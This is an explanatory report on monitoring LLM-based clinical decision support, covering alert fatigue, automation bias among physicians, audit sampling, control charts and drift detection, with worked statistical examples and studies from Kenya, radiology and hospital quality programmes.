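In an earlier study at Penda, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get the AI's comments. Reviewers considered the comments helpful in 86% of visits, but officers made no changes in response in 62%. The AI made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared fully or partly in the final notes. Some officers may have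 planned the same treatment anyway, and follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians see so many unimportant warnings that they start dismissing them without much thought. Hospitals have had this problem for years with software that warns of drug interactions and allergies. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so clinicians also dismiss the warnings that could prevent harm.

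A high override rate does not by itself prove fatigue, because clinicians should dismiss false alarms. In the hypothetical service, the better checker raises 585 flags a month, of which 495 are false. A physician with perfect judgement would dismiss the false flags, which are 85% of the total. A physician who dismissed every flag unread would also be right 85% of the time, but she would let through all 90 errors the checker had found. The clinic has to look at what happens to the true flags to tell these two physicians apart.

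Override rates also depend on who receives the alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 4% in emergency departments, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology. It was 60% for patients who had taken such a drug before. Some of those overrides were probably justified, because a doctor may reasonably continue a painkiller that the patient has tolerated for years.

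Alert fatigue can cancel out much of the benefit of a good checker. If the checker flags 90 of the service's 100 serious errors a month but physicians act correctly on only half of those flags, the service corrects only 45 errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other information shows it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by giving clinicians faulty advice.

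*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate LLM output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they chose. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

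Those physicians scored an average of 14 percentage points lower across all six cases, after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger.

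Breast imaging studies show the same problem. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation published in 2026, residents assessed cases with correct or deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk. Residents early in their training did much worse with the wrong estimates, while the performance of advanced residents stayed steady. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists believed a new AI product was rating mammograms. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

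| Participants | Measure | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in Pakistan | Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in three of six cases) |
| Breast imaging residents | Correct management decision | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Correct mammogram rating | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Correct mammogram rating | 82.3% | 45.5% |

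These experiments may exaggerate or understate the problem in clinics. Participants knew that no real patient would suffer, which may have made them less careful. But the advice was wrong far more often than in a service with a 1% error rate, where a physician could go days without seeing a mistake and stop expecting one.

Showing the evidence behind a recommendation can make automation bias worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

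The physicians were good at resisting wrong advice unless a citation seemed to support it. When the LLM was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought none of the sources supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been harder to spot. Still, the result matters for any checker that displays a guideline passage beside its flag. The passage saves time, but the physician has to check that it applies to the patient.

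Explanations from the AI do not reliably keep physicians from being misled. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a misleading LLM response, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, adds that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

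In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of assisted physicians from those of unassisted ones. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it does not show what physicians do in the few cases where the advice is wrong.

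Human review can also remove many errors. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find because the reviewer has to notice something that is not there. For the same reason, a physician who approves an AI's treatment plan could easily overlook a missing statin.

### Testing the reviewers

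A clinic can measure how well its physicians review cases by adding test cases to their queue. Some should contain a known error with a correct flag, to see whether the physician acts on it. Others should contain sound advice with a false flag, to see whether the physician changes the advice needlessly. If physicians also review unflagged recommendations, a few of those should contain planted errors too. The software must keep test cases from reaching a pharmacy, and physicians should know beforehand that the queue contains some.

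The bias experiments above show that planted errors can reveal weaknesses that ordinary statistics would miss, but not that hidden tests in a live clinic make physicians more careful. Results for one physician are also imprecise. If she catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 75%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The clinic should pool results across physicians before changing the system and not discipline anyone over a handful of cases.

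In a blind second reading, a second physician reviews a random selection of real cases without seeing the AI's verdict or the first physician's decision. Random selection avoids a weakness in Utah's early figures, for which a second physician reviewed only the disagreements.

However, the Penda panel shows that a second opinion is not reliably correct. The physicians had received training and worked examples, but their kappa on whether there was a treatment error was only 0.22. With errors in about half of the visits, this means that two physicians agreed about 61% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. For serious cases, a clinic should use two independent reviewers and a third to settle disagreements, as the Kenyan trial did when judging treatment failures.

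Recorded reasons for overriding an alert are easier to collect. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which covers alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (60%). Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. These reasons defer action without disputing the alert, so the clinic has to check later whether the follow-up happened. The written comments were more informative. Some clinicians wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, and others that another doctor should decide.

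Recorded reasons and override rates can also expose a faulty alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert telling physicians to verify a patient's home medicines. It could appear before the pharmacists had finished their part, when the physician could do little about it, and more training would not have fixed that. These studies show that recorded reasons help diagnose problems, but not that requiring a reason improves decisions.

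### Making the review better

Some evidence supports reducing the number of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version better. The same review cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose. Neither finding establishes a safe number of cases per hour, so a clinic has to set its own limit, for example by comparing how many planted errors physicians catch at different review speeds.

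A manager who counts only the errors that physicians find could set the limit on flags per hour too high. Suppose 15% of flags are correct, and a physician catches 80% of real errors when she reviews ten flags an hour but 50% when she reviews twenty. At the faster pace she finds 1.5 errors an hour instead of 1.2, but she also approves 1.5 errors an hour instead of 0.3.

Warnings about the AI's reliability can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases, three of them with faulty advice from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence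 interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested these cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

A more direct protection is to have the physician record her own judgement before she sees the AI's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own, and 82% after they saw the analysis and revised their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

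The trial shows that answering first may lower accuracy somewhat when the AI is good, but not how much it protects physicians when the AI is wrong. The researchers had not planted errors, and the AI on its own scored at least as well as either group of physicians, so deferring to it would have raised a physician's score. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had also answered first, and they still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed convincing. Recording the first answer at least lets a clinic count these reversals.

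The AI's recommendation should also be independent of the physician's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that the answers influenced it anyway. Agreement between the two was then weaker evidence that both were right. It is safer for the software to store the AI's recommendation before the physician starts and reveal it only after she has entered her own.

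In the trial, answering first took about a minute longer per case, although that difference could also be due to chance. An extra minute for each of the 585 monthly flags would add almost ten hours of physician time a month. A clinic that cannot spare this time could have physicians answer first only for the most dangerous drugs and a random sample of other cases. The random sample would show how often the AI changes the physicians' minds for the worse.

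## Finding a rising error rate: audit samples and statistical alarms

Careful review helps only with the cases that reach a reviewer. Suppose the vendor updates the hypothetical assistant, and its serious errors rise from 100 a month to 300. If the checker can't recognise the 200 new errors, it flags them at the same rate as acceptable recommendations. It still catches 90 of the old errors and flags 5% of the other 9,900 recommendations, so the monthly total stays at 585 flags while harm to patients at least triples.

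Such blind spots are realistic. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of decision support for children's care in which LLM judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another test, judges could barely tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. Only an audit sample that includes unflagged outputs will reveal errors that the judges miss.

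### Drawing the audit sample

In the simplest audit, software picks recommendations at random from all 10,000, whether or not the checker flagged them. Reviewers judge the assistant's original recommendations, because physicians' corrections would hide its errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that reviewers should not see the checker's verdict, because it could sway them. They also want random checks of cases where the checker and a clinician agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

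Voluntary ratings can't replace a random sample. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that lets doctors rate any AI output. Over 13 weeks they rated 14.9% of the returned reports, and 78% of the ratings were positive. Doctors may have rated mostly the outputs that annoyed or impressed them, so the error rate among the other 85% could be quite different.

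The size of the sample depends on how rare the errors are. If a share *p* of all outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 reviews, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.049 = 95%.

An error rate of 3% would need only 99 reviews for the same chance, but a rate of 0.1% would need nearly 3,000. These numbers barely depend on how many outputs the service produces, so a small clinic has to review a much larger share of its outputs than a large hospital does.

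Finding individual errors is easier than measuring how often they occur. If reviewers find three errors in 300 outputs, the true error rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A single month's audit of this size can therefore hardly distinguish a 1% error rate from one nearly three times as high.

A random sample also contains few of the most dangerous cases, which was the weakness of Utah's original rule for blood thinners. If such drugs make up 4% of recommendations and their error rate rises from 1% to 10%, the overall rate increases only from 1% to 1.36%. A risk-weighted sample includes more of these cases, as in this hypothetical month.

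| Group | Recommendations | Reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 585 | 100 | 15 |
| Not flagged, high-risk drug | 1,415 | 100 | 2 |
| Not flagged, other | 8,000 | 100 | 0 |

The reviewers found 17 errors in 300 outputs, or 5.7%, but this overstates the overall rate because flagged cases are so common in the sample. To correct for this, the clinic multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of all recommendations:

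(0.0585 × 15%) + (0.1415 × 2%) + (0.80 × 0%) = 1.2%.

This sample is weakest for its largest group, where finding no errors in 100 reviews is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, or as many as 240 missed errors a month. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing targeted samples separately from random ones. A clinic could use 300 random reviews to track the overall rate and add a smaller sample of high-risk cases.

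### Control charts

Audit counts vary by chance even when nothing has changed. To separate this variation from real changes, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) suggest control charts in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*. Factories and hospital quality departments already use these charts, which plot a number over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a preset limit. Staff then have to look for the cause.

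The most basic version, the Shewhart chart, often puts the limit three standard deviations above the expected count. With *n* = 300 reviews and an expected error rate of *p* = 1%, this is

*np* + 3√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = 3 + (3 × 1.72) = 8.2.

Nine errors in a month would cross this limit. A clinic that wants earlier warnings can set the alarm at eight, which gives a false alarm about once every seven years.

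A Shewhart chart judges each month separately, so it can miss several bad months in a row if none of them crosses the limit. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess errors instead. Each month, the clinic takes the running total *S* from the previous month, adds the new error count *X*, and subtracts an allowance *k*. If the result is negative, the total resets to zero:

*S*(this month) = max(0, *S*(last month) + *X* − *k*).

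The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a limit *h*. The allowance *k* should lie between the usual count and the count that would worry the clinic. A clinic that expects three errors a month and wants to detect a rise to six might set *k* = 4 and *h* = 6. If the next four monthly audits find 3, 5, 7 and 6 errors, *S* is 0, 1, 4 and then 6, and the alarm sounds in the fourth month. A Shewhart chart with an alarm at eight errors would not have sounded in any of those months.

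The table gives the average time to an alarm for an audit of 300 outputs a month, with the CUSUM chart's total starting at zero.

| Rule | False alarm, rate still 1% | Rate rises to 1.5% | Rate rises to 2% | Rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 6 errors | 1 year | 3.4 months | 1.8 months | 1.1 months |
| Alarm at 8 errors | 7 years | 12 months | 3.9 months | 1.5 months |
| Alarm at 10 errors | 76 years | 59 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |
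| CUSUM, *k* = 4, *h* = 6 | 11 years | 8.9 months | 3.6 months | 1.7 months |

A lower limit detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Compared with an alarm at eight errors, the CUSUM chart causes fewer false alarms and detects small rises sooner. It is slightly slower when the error rate triples, so a clinic could use both.

*KAISEN* (2026), which monitors risk models for different groups of patients, shows the same trade-off in 48 simulated runs. Doubling the CUSUM limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the chart detected the change in 38 runs instead of 41, and the average delay for detected changes rose from about 1.5 time windows to 2.9.

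Another option, the exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent months more weight. The new average is λ times the latest count plus (1 − λ) times the old average, where λ is between 0 and 1. A small λ smooths out chance variation but makes the chart slower to react to a sudden jump.

### Testing after every review

A clinic that doesn't want to wait for the end of the month can use a sequential test, which updates the evidence after each reviewed output. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible error rates, here 1% and 3%. Every output adds the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 3% than at 1%:

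- A serious error adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01) = 1.10.
- An acceptable recommendation adds ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) = −0.02.

Suppose the clinic accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real rise. The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) = 4.5, and the test ends without an alarm when the total falls to ln(0.10 ÷ 0.99) = −2.3. Five errors in the first 40 reviews would trigger the alarm. If the reviews instead began with 113 acceptable recommendations in a row, the test would end without one. If the true error rate is 3%, the test takes roughly 300 reviews on average. A test with a fixed sample size would need at least 500 for the same chances of a false alarm or a miss.

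These limits apply to a single test. A clinic that starts a new test after each all-clear will eventually get a false alarm, so it has to plan for the whole period of monitoring. Ordinary significance tests have the same problem. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a fresh sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

### How much sooner an audit finds the problem

Suppose the assistant's serious error rate jumps from 1% to 3%, so that it makes 300 serious errors a month instead of 100. A monthly audit of 300 outputs would then find an average of nine errors instead of three. If eight or more errors trigger the alarm, the chance of detecting the change in any one month is about 68%, and detection takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5 months.

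Complaints reveal a rise in errors more slowly because people report so few of them. If people report one error in 100, as in the earlier example, reports rise from one to three a month. The table also includes a service where reporting is ten times rarer.

| What the clinic counts | Monthly average before and after | Alarm at | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detection | Extra serious errors by then |
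|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in an audit of 300 | 3, then 9 | 8 | 7 years | 1.5 months | 300 |
| Reports, 1 error in 100 | 1, then 3 | 4 | 4 years | 3 months | 570 |
| Reports, 1 error in 1,000 | 0.1, then 0.3 | 2 | 18 years | 27 months | 5,400 |

In the last row, the clinic could treat every report as an alarm. It would then detect the rise in about four months but would also have a false alarm about every ten months. That may be acceptable, since investigating one report takes little effort.

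The audit is faster partly because it is large. An audit of 100 outputs would find one error per month before the change and three per month afterwards, the same numbers as the reports in the second row. A clinic can review more outputs, but it has little control over how many people complain. At six minutes each, 300 reviews take 30 hours a month.

The calculation assumes that the rise is sudden, that errors occur independently, and that staff finish each audit within the month. It favors complaints as a way to detect the rise, because it assumes that each report arrives in the same month as the error and that people's willingness to report stays constant. The man who took metformin for four months before he fell ill would not have complained until the fifth month.

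The calculation also favors the audit by assuming perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 80% of serious errors and wrongly mark 2% of acceptable recommendations as errors. They would count about eight errors a month before the change and 13 afterwards. To keep false alarms as rare as before, the clinic would have to set its alarm at 16, and detection would take about four months. Reviewer mistakes are a serious concern because the physicians who rated the Kenyan notes often disagreed about treatment errors. Having a second reviewer check each suspected error could remove many of the wrong marks.

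### What can drift

An audit can show that the error rate has risen, but staff still have to find out why. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, for example when a clinic starts to see older patients.
- **Label shift:** a condition becomes more or less common, like flu in winter.
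- **Concept drift:** the same inputs no longer lead to the same correct answer, for example after a guideline changes.

They argue that most monitoring is manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose a series of formal tests with known error rates instead. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ, where *M*₀ is performance before deployment, *M*₁ is performance now and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. It then looks for the patients most affected.

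The margin is useful because, with enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Writing the margin down beforehand also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But the test's error rates hold only if its assumptions do, and testing performance requires correct answers for recent patients, which are often late or expensive. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge this shortage. They also limit their proposal to predictive models, excluding LLMs.

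A hospital can monitor a model without those answers, as the Mayo Clinic has done. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes the clinic's platform for monitoring Control Tower, a model that predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. The model uses 126 features, such as laboratory results and vital signs, and runs about 80,000 times a day. The platform compares the last two weeks of inputs and risk scores with the model's training data. Four staff members took turns checking the platform every Monday and Thursday, and each check usually took five to ten minutes.

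The team once noticed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which doctors use to detect heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that did not appear in the training data. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old feature. Probably nobody would have complained about this fault, because the model still produced plausible scores.

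The platform also marks a feature red when it differs significantly from the training data, using a significance threshold of 0.05. With 126 features, about six would turn red in a single round of tests even if nothing had changed. The platform ranks features by their importance to the model, which helps staff decide what to investigate first.

When something went wrong, staff sent clinicians a colour-coded message. Yellow meant using the scores with caution, for example because they were a day old, and red meant not using the tool until the team fixed it. Most of the recorded problems were ordinary computer faults, such as server restarts and slow databases. By July 2023 the platform had been in use for two years, but the team had never built the planned check for concept drift because it required a separate system to collect patients' outcomes. The platform could therefore detect unusual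 inputs but not measure whether the predictions had become less accurate.

Conversely, an average measure can hide a fault. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients well by risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted from the actual ones. The same review cites a test in which GPT-4 changed its answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later.

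The judge that checks the clinical AI can drift too. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial note-writing tools in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. They suggest having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. If its verdicts on these cases change, the judge has changed, whether or not the clinical AI has too.

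### Late outcomes and prevented outcomes

Some outcomes, such as a heart attack that a statin would have prevented, happen too late to be useful for monitoring. A hospital can use an earlier substitute, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but Dolin and colleagues warn that these substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time. Auditors can check the AI's advice without waiting for outcomes.

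Outcomes can also mislead because clinicians act on predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Doctors give high-risk patients an early follow-up appointment, which prevents some of the readmissions and makes the model appear to have been wrong about those patients.

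Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 40% chance of readmission, and a follow-up appointment halves that chance. If doctors arrange follow-up for 400 of them, 320 patients return and the model's measured PPV is 32%. If doctors come to trust the model and arrange follow-up for 800, only 240 return and the PPV falls to 24%. A control chart could raise an alarm even though the model is as good as before and patients are doing better.

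A hospital can try to correct for this by estimating what would have happened without treatment, but it needs to know why doctors treated some patients and not others. Assigning follow-up at random would give cleaner data, although few hospitals would want to withhold a useful appointment from high-risk patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a method intended to distinguish changes in the data caused by the model itself from those with outside causes.

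Counting only patient harm also misses errors in treatment advice that physicians correct. When a physician stops the metformin prescription for the man with an eGFR of 24, the man never develops lactic acidosis, so the assistant's advice looks harmless and the physician's review looks unnecessary. An audit of the assistant's original recommendations still counts the error.

### Monitoring LLMs by capability

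A hospital may use one LLM for dozens of tasks, too many to audit each one thoroughly. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes pooling tasks that rely on the same capability, such as summarizing, translating or answering questions. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses an LLM to write discharge summaries, visit notes and instructions for patients. The LLM occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely to attract attention. When staff combine the results, they find that omissions occur whenever the input is too long, and one fix helps all three tasks.

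Pooling audits across tasks works better than charting each task separately if the fault affects every task. Suppose the hospital audits 100 outputs a month from each of the three tasks, and the error rate rises from 1% to 3% in all of them. The pooled chart detects the rise in about 1.5 months, compared with about three months for a chart of any one task. Together, the three separate charts would also give a false alarm about every 18 months, compared with every seven years for the pooled chart. If only one task gets worse, however, the pooled count rises only from three errors a month to five, and detection takes more than seven months. Pooling should therefore supplement separate charts for the tasks where mistakes do the most harm.

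Kellogg and colleagues make a similar exception for very high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations without a human reviewer, which they write will probably still need their own monitoring. They also suggest that LLM judges screen most outputs, while people review the flagged ones and periodically check the judges. Those checks have to include outputs that the judges passed, for the reason given at the start of this section. The proposed framework still needs testing in hospitals, and it does not specify alarm limits.

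### Using radiologists' reports to check AI

In radiology, a hospital can compare the AI's findings with the reports that radiologists already write on nearly every scan. LLMs can now read these reports and record whether the radiologist found, for example, a blood clot, so the hospital can make this comparison on thousands of scans.

Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues at Emory University did this for two commercial products in 2023 (*Beyond FDA Clearance*). The product that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, had a sensitivity of 80.3% on 8,966 scans, compared with 93.0% in the data behind its FDA clearance. Its specificity was higher (98.0% against 93.7%), so it may have been running at a stricter setting, or the hospital's cases may have been different. The second product, which detects brain bleeds, performed about as well as in its clearance data. Both products did worst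 on outpatients.

Large comparisons can also suggest causes of errors. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade et al., 2025) covered 332,809 head scans from 37 American radiology practices. In a random sample of 200 scans that the AI had marked positive, the odds of a false positive were about seven times as high with Philips scanners. The small sample makes this figure imprecise, but a practice that buys new scanners should watch its error rate closely.

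*Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a study on AI company Aidoc's website, added an alarm. The study counted disagreements between the AI and an LLM's reading of the reports on 11,999 scans, and defined drift as a disagreement rate above the expected range for seven days in a row. When the AI's specificity fell by 2–3%, disagreements doubled or tripled, and the system could detect this in about three weeks. Radiologists who reviewed 29 alerts also found four clots that the original reports had not recorded.

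The LLM that reads the reports is another source of error. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), Flanders, Peng and colleagues had nine LLMs read reports on 29,766 head scans. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the LLMs and the brain-bleed AI disagreed, and found 14% of them too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. The LLMs often mistook scalp swelling for bleeding inside the skull. The AI's measured performance also depended on which LLMs read the reports, so a hospital that changes its LLM could see that measurement drift even if the AI hasn't changed.

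A deeper problem is that the radiologists in these studies could usually see the AI's result before they wrote their reports. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large health system as it introduced AI for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started to defer to it, and a chart of agreement would show a large improvement in either case.

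High overall agreement can also hide falling agreement on positive scans, which matter most. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that an Aidoc product agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, including 93.75% of positive scans. These figures imply that only about 9% of the scans were positive. If agreement on positive scans fell to 80%, overall agreement would still be 96.6%. Hospitals should therefore chart agreement on positive and negative scans separately and have some radiologists read a random sample without seeing the AI's result.

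Comparing several AI products does not depend on radiologists. Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, compared the predictions of three chest X-ray products on 3,993 images from one clinic. When COVID-19 reached the clinic in June 2020, the predictions of all three shifted sharply from the month before. The gap between the first and second products more than doubled, while the gap between the first and third shrank by about two-thirds. The method detected a change but could not show which product, if any, had become less accurate. A hospital could also chart how often the Stanford ensemble of Fang and colleagues disagrees with the product it monitors, but this would have the same limitation.

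### When AI signs off normal X-rays alone

An AI's reading can't be compared with a radiologist's if no radiologist reads the scan. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals for AI to report normal chest X-rays by itself. A product from Oxipit has European certification for this use, but British radiation rules require a human to sign each report. The proposals are attractive because Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and chest X-rays make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging.

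Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals would lose their usual discrepancy audits. They consider incident reports insufficient and suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal. These should preferably appear among the radiologists' other work, because someone who knows that the AI cleared every image on a list will expect to see nothing wrong.

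The number of re-reads depends on which misses the hospital wants to detect. Studies that Nash and colleagues cite found sensitivities above 99%, with specificities between 28% and 67%. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, 3,000 of them abnormal, and its AI has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. The AI signs off 3,530 X-rays, including 30 abnormal ones. Re-reading 300 of them would reveal two or three misses in an average month. If the AI's sensitivity fell to 97%, it would reveal seven or eight, and a control chart would show the change within a couple of months. Radiologists would still avoid more than 90% of the reading that the AI took over.

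Many missed abnormalities are minor, however. If only one in ten is serious, such as an early tumour, the 300 re-reads would reveal a serious miss about once every four months. Tracking serious misses as closely as all misses would take about 3,000 re-reads a month, which would use up most of the time saved. Ten similar hospitals could instead re-read 300 each and pool their results, as long as they used the same version of the AI. Each hospital would still need its own chart, because a fault caused by one hospital's X-ray machine could easily go unnoticed in the pooled total.

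## Who acts on a warning: hospitals, companies and regulators

Suppose the monthly audit of the hypothetical service finds nine serious errors instead of the usual three, which triggers an alarm on the control chart. The alarm makes patients safer only when someone restricts the assistant, finds the people who have already received bad advice and has the fault fixed. The clinic can do some of this alone, but the vendor has some of the information the clinic needs.

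### From the alarm to the restart

The table gives one workable division of the tasks. In a small clinic, the same physician may fill several of the roles.

| Step | Who decides | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Clinical lead, with a data scientist | Clinic: audit sample and patient records |
| Restrict or pause | Clinical lead, or the physician on duty in an emergency | Clinic: types of error. Vendor: whether the old version is still available |
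| Find affected patients | Medical director | Clinic: log of recommendations and patient records. Vendor: time of the change and list of other customers |
| Trace the cause | Data scientist and vendor together | Vendor: model, instructions and version history. Clinic: data feeds |
| Repair | Vendor for the model, clinic's IT staff for the data feeds | Whoever runs the faulty part |
| Retest | Safety board | Clinic: test cases with known answers |
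| Restart | Safety board | Clinic: test results. Vendor: which version will run |

Several organisations recommend settling these roles in advance. IHI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare quality, describes hospitals that assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model and a safety board that includes the heads of medical informatics and quality. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* proposes setting escalation pathways in advance so that monitoring results reach people with the authority to act on them.

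To confirm the alarm, a second physician re-reads the nine cases, and the data scientist checks that the audit drew its sample in the usual way. A stricter new reviewer could have caused the rise. But if the rise is real, the assistant is making 200 extra serious errors a month, and a week's delay would allow nearly 50 of them. The alarm is also probably right. If real jumps of this size happen every two years and false alarms every seven, the clinic will see seven real alarms and two false ones in 14 years. The clinic should therefore restrict the assistant while it checks, provided the restriction does little harm.

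A clinic can restrict only part of what the assistant does. Suppose six of the nine errors involve drugs that are dangerous for people with weak kidneys, and these drugs make up 600 of the 10,000 monthly recommendations. At six minutes each, a physician would need 60 hours a month to approve those 600 beforehand, compared with 1,000 hours for all 10,000. If the clinic can't spare 60 hours, it can switch the assistant off for those drugs. It should stop the whole service if the errors have no clear pattern or could kill someone quickly, and it needs a plan for treating patients without the assistant.

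Physician approval effectively restricts the software only if physicians catch its errors. In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, questioned how much protection a nominal human review of X-rays provides, according to Health Data Management. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every image, but a brief glance can meet that requirement, so it does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors. Schabacker also asked, "Who has the authority?" Hospitals need people who can override the software at once, suspend it across a unit, and decide when it is safe to use again. Drills can show whether this arrangement works overnight.

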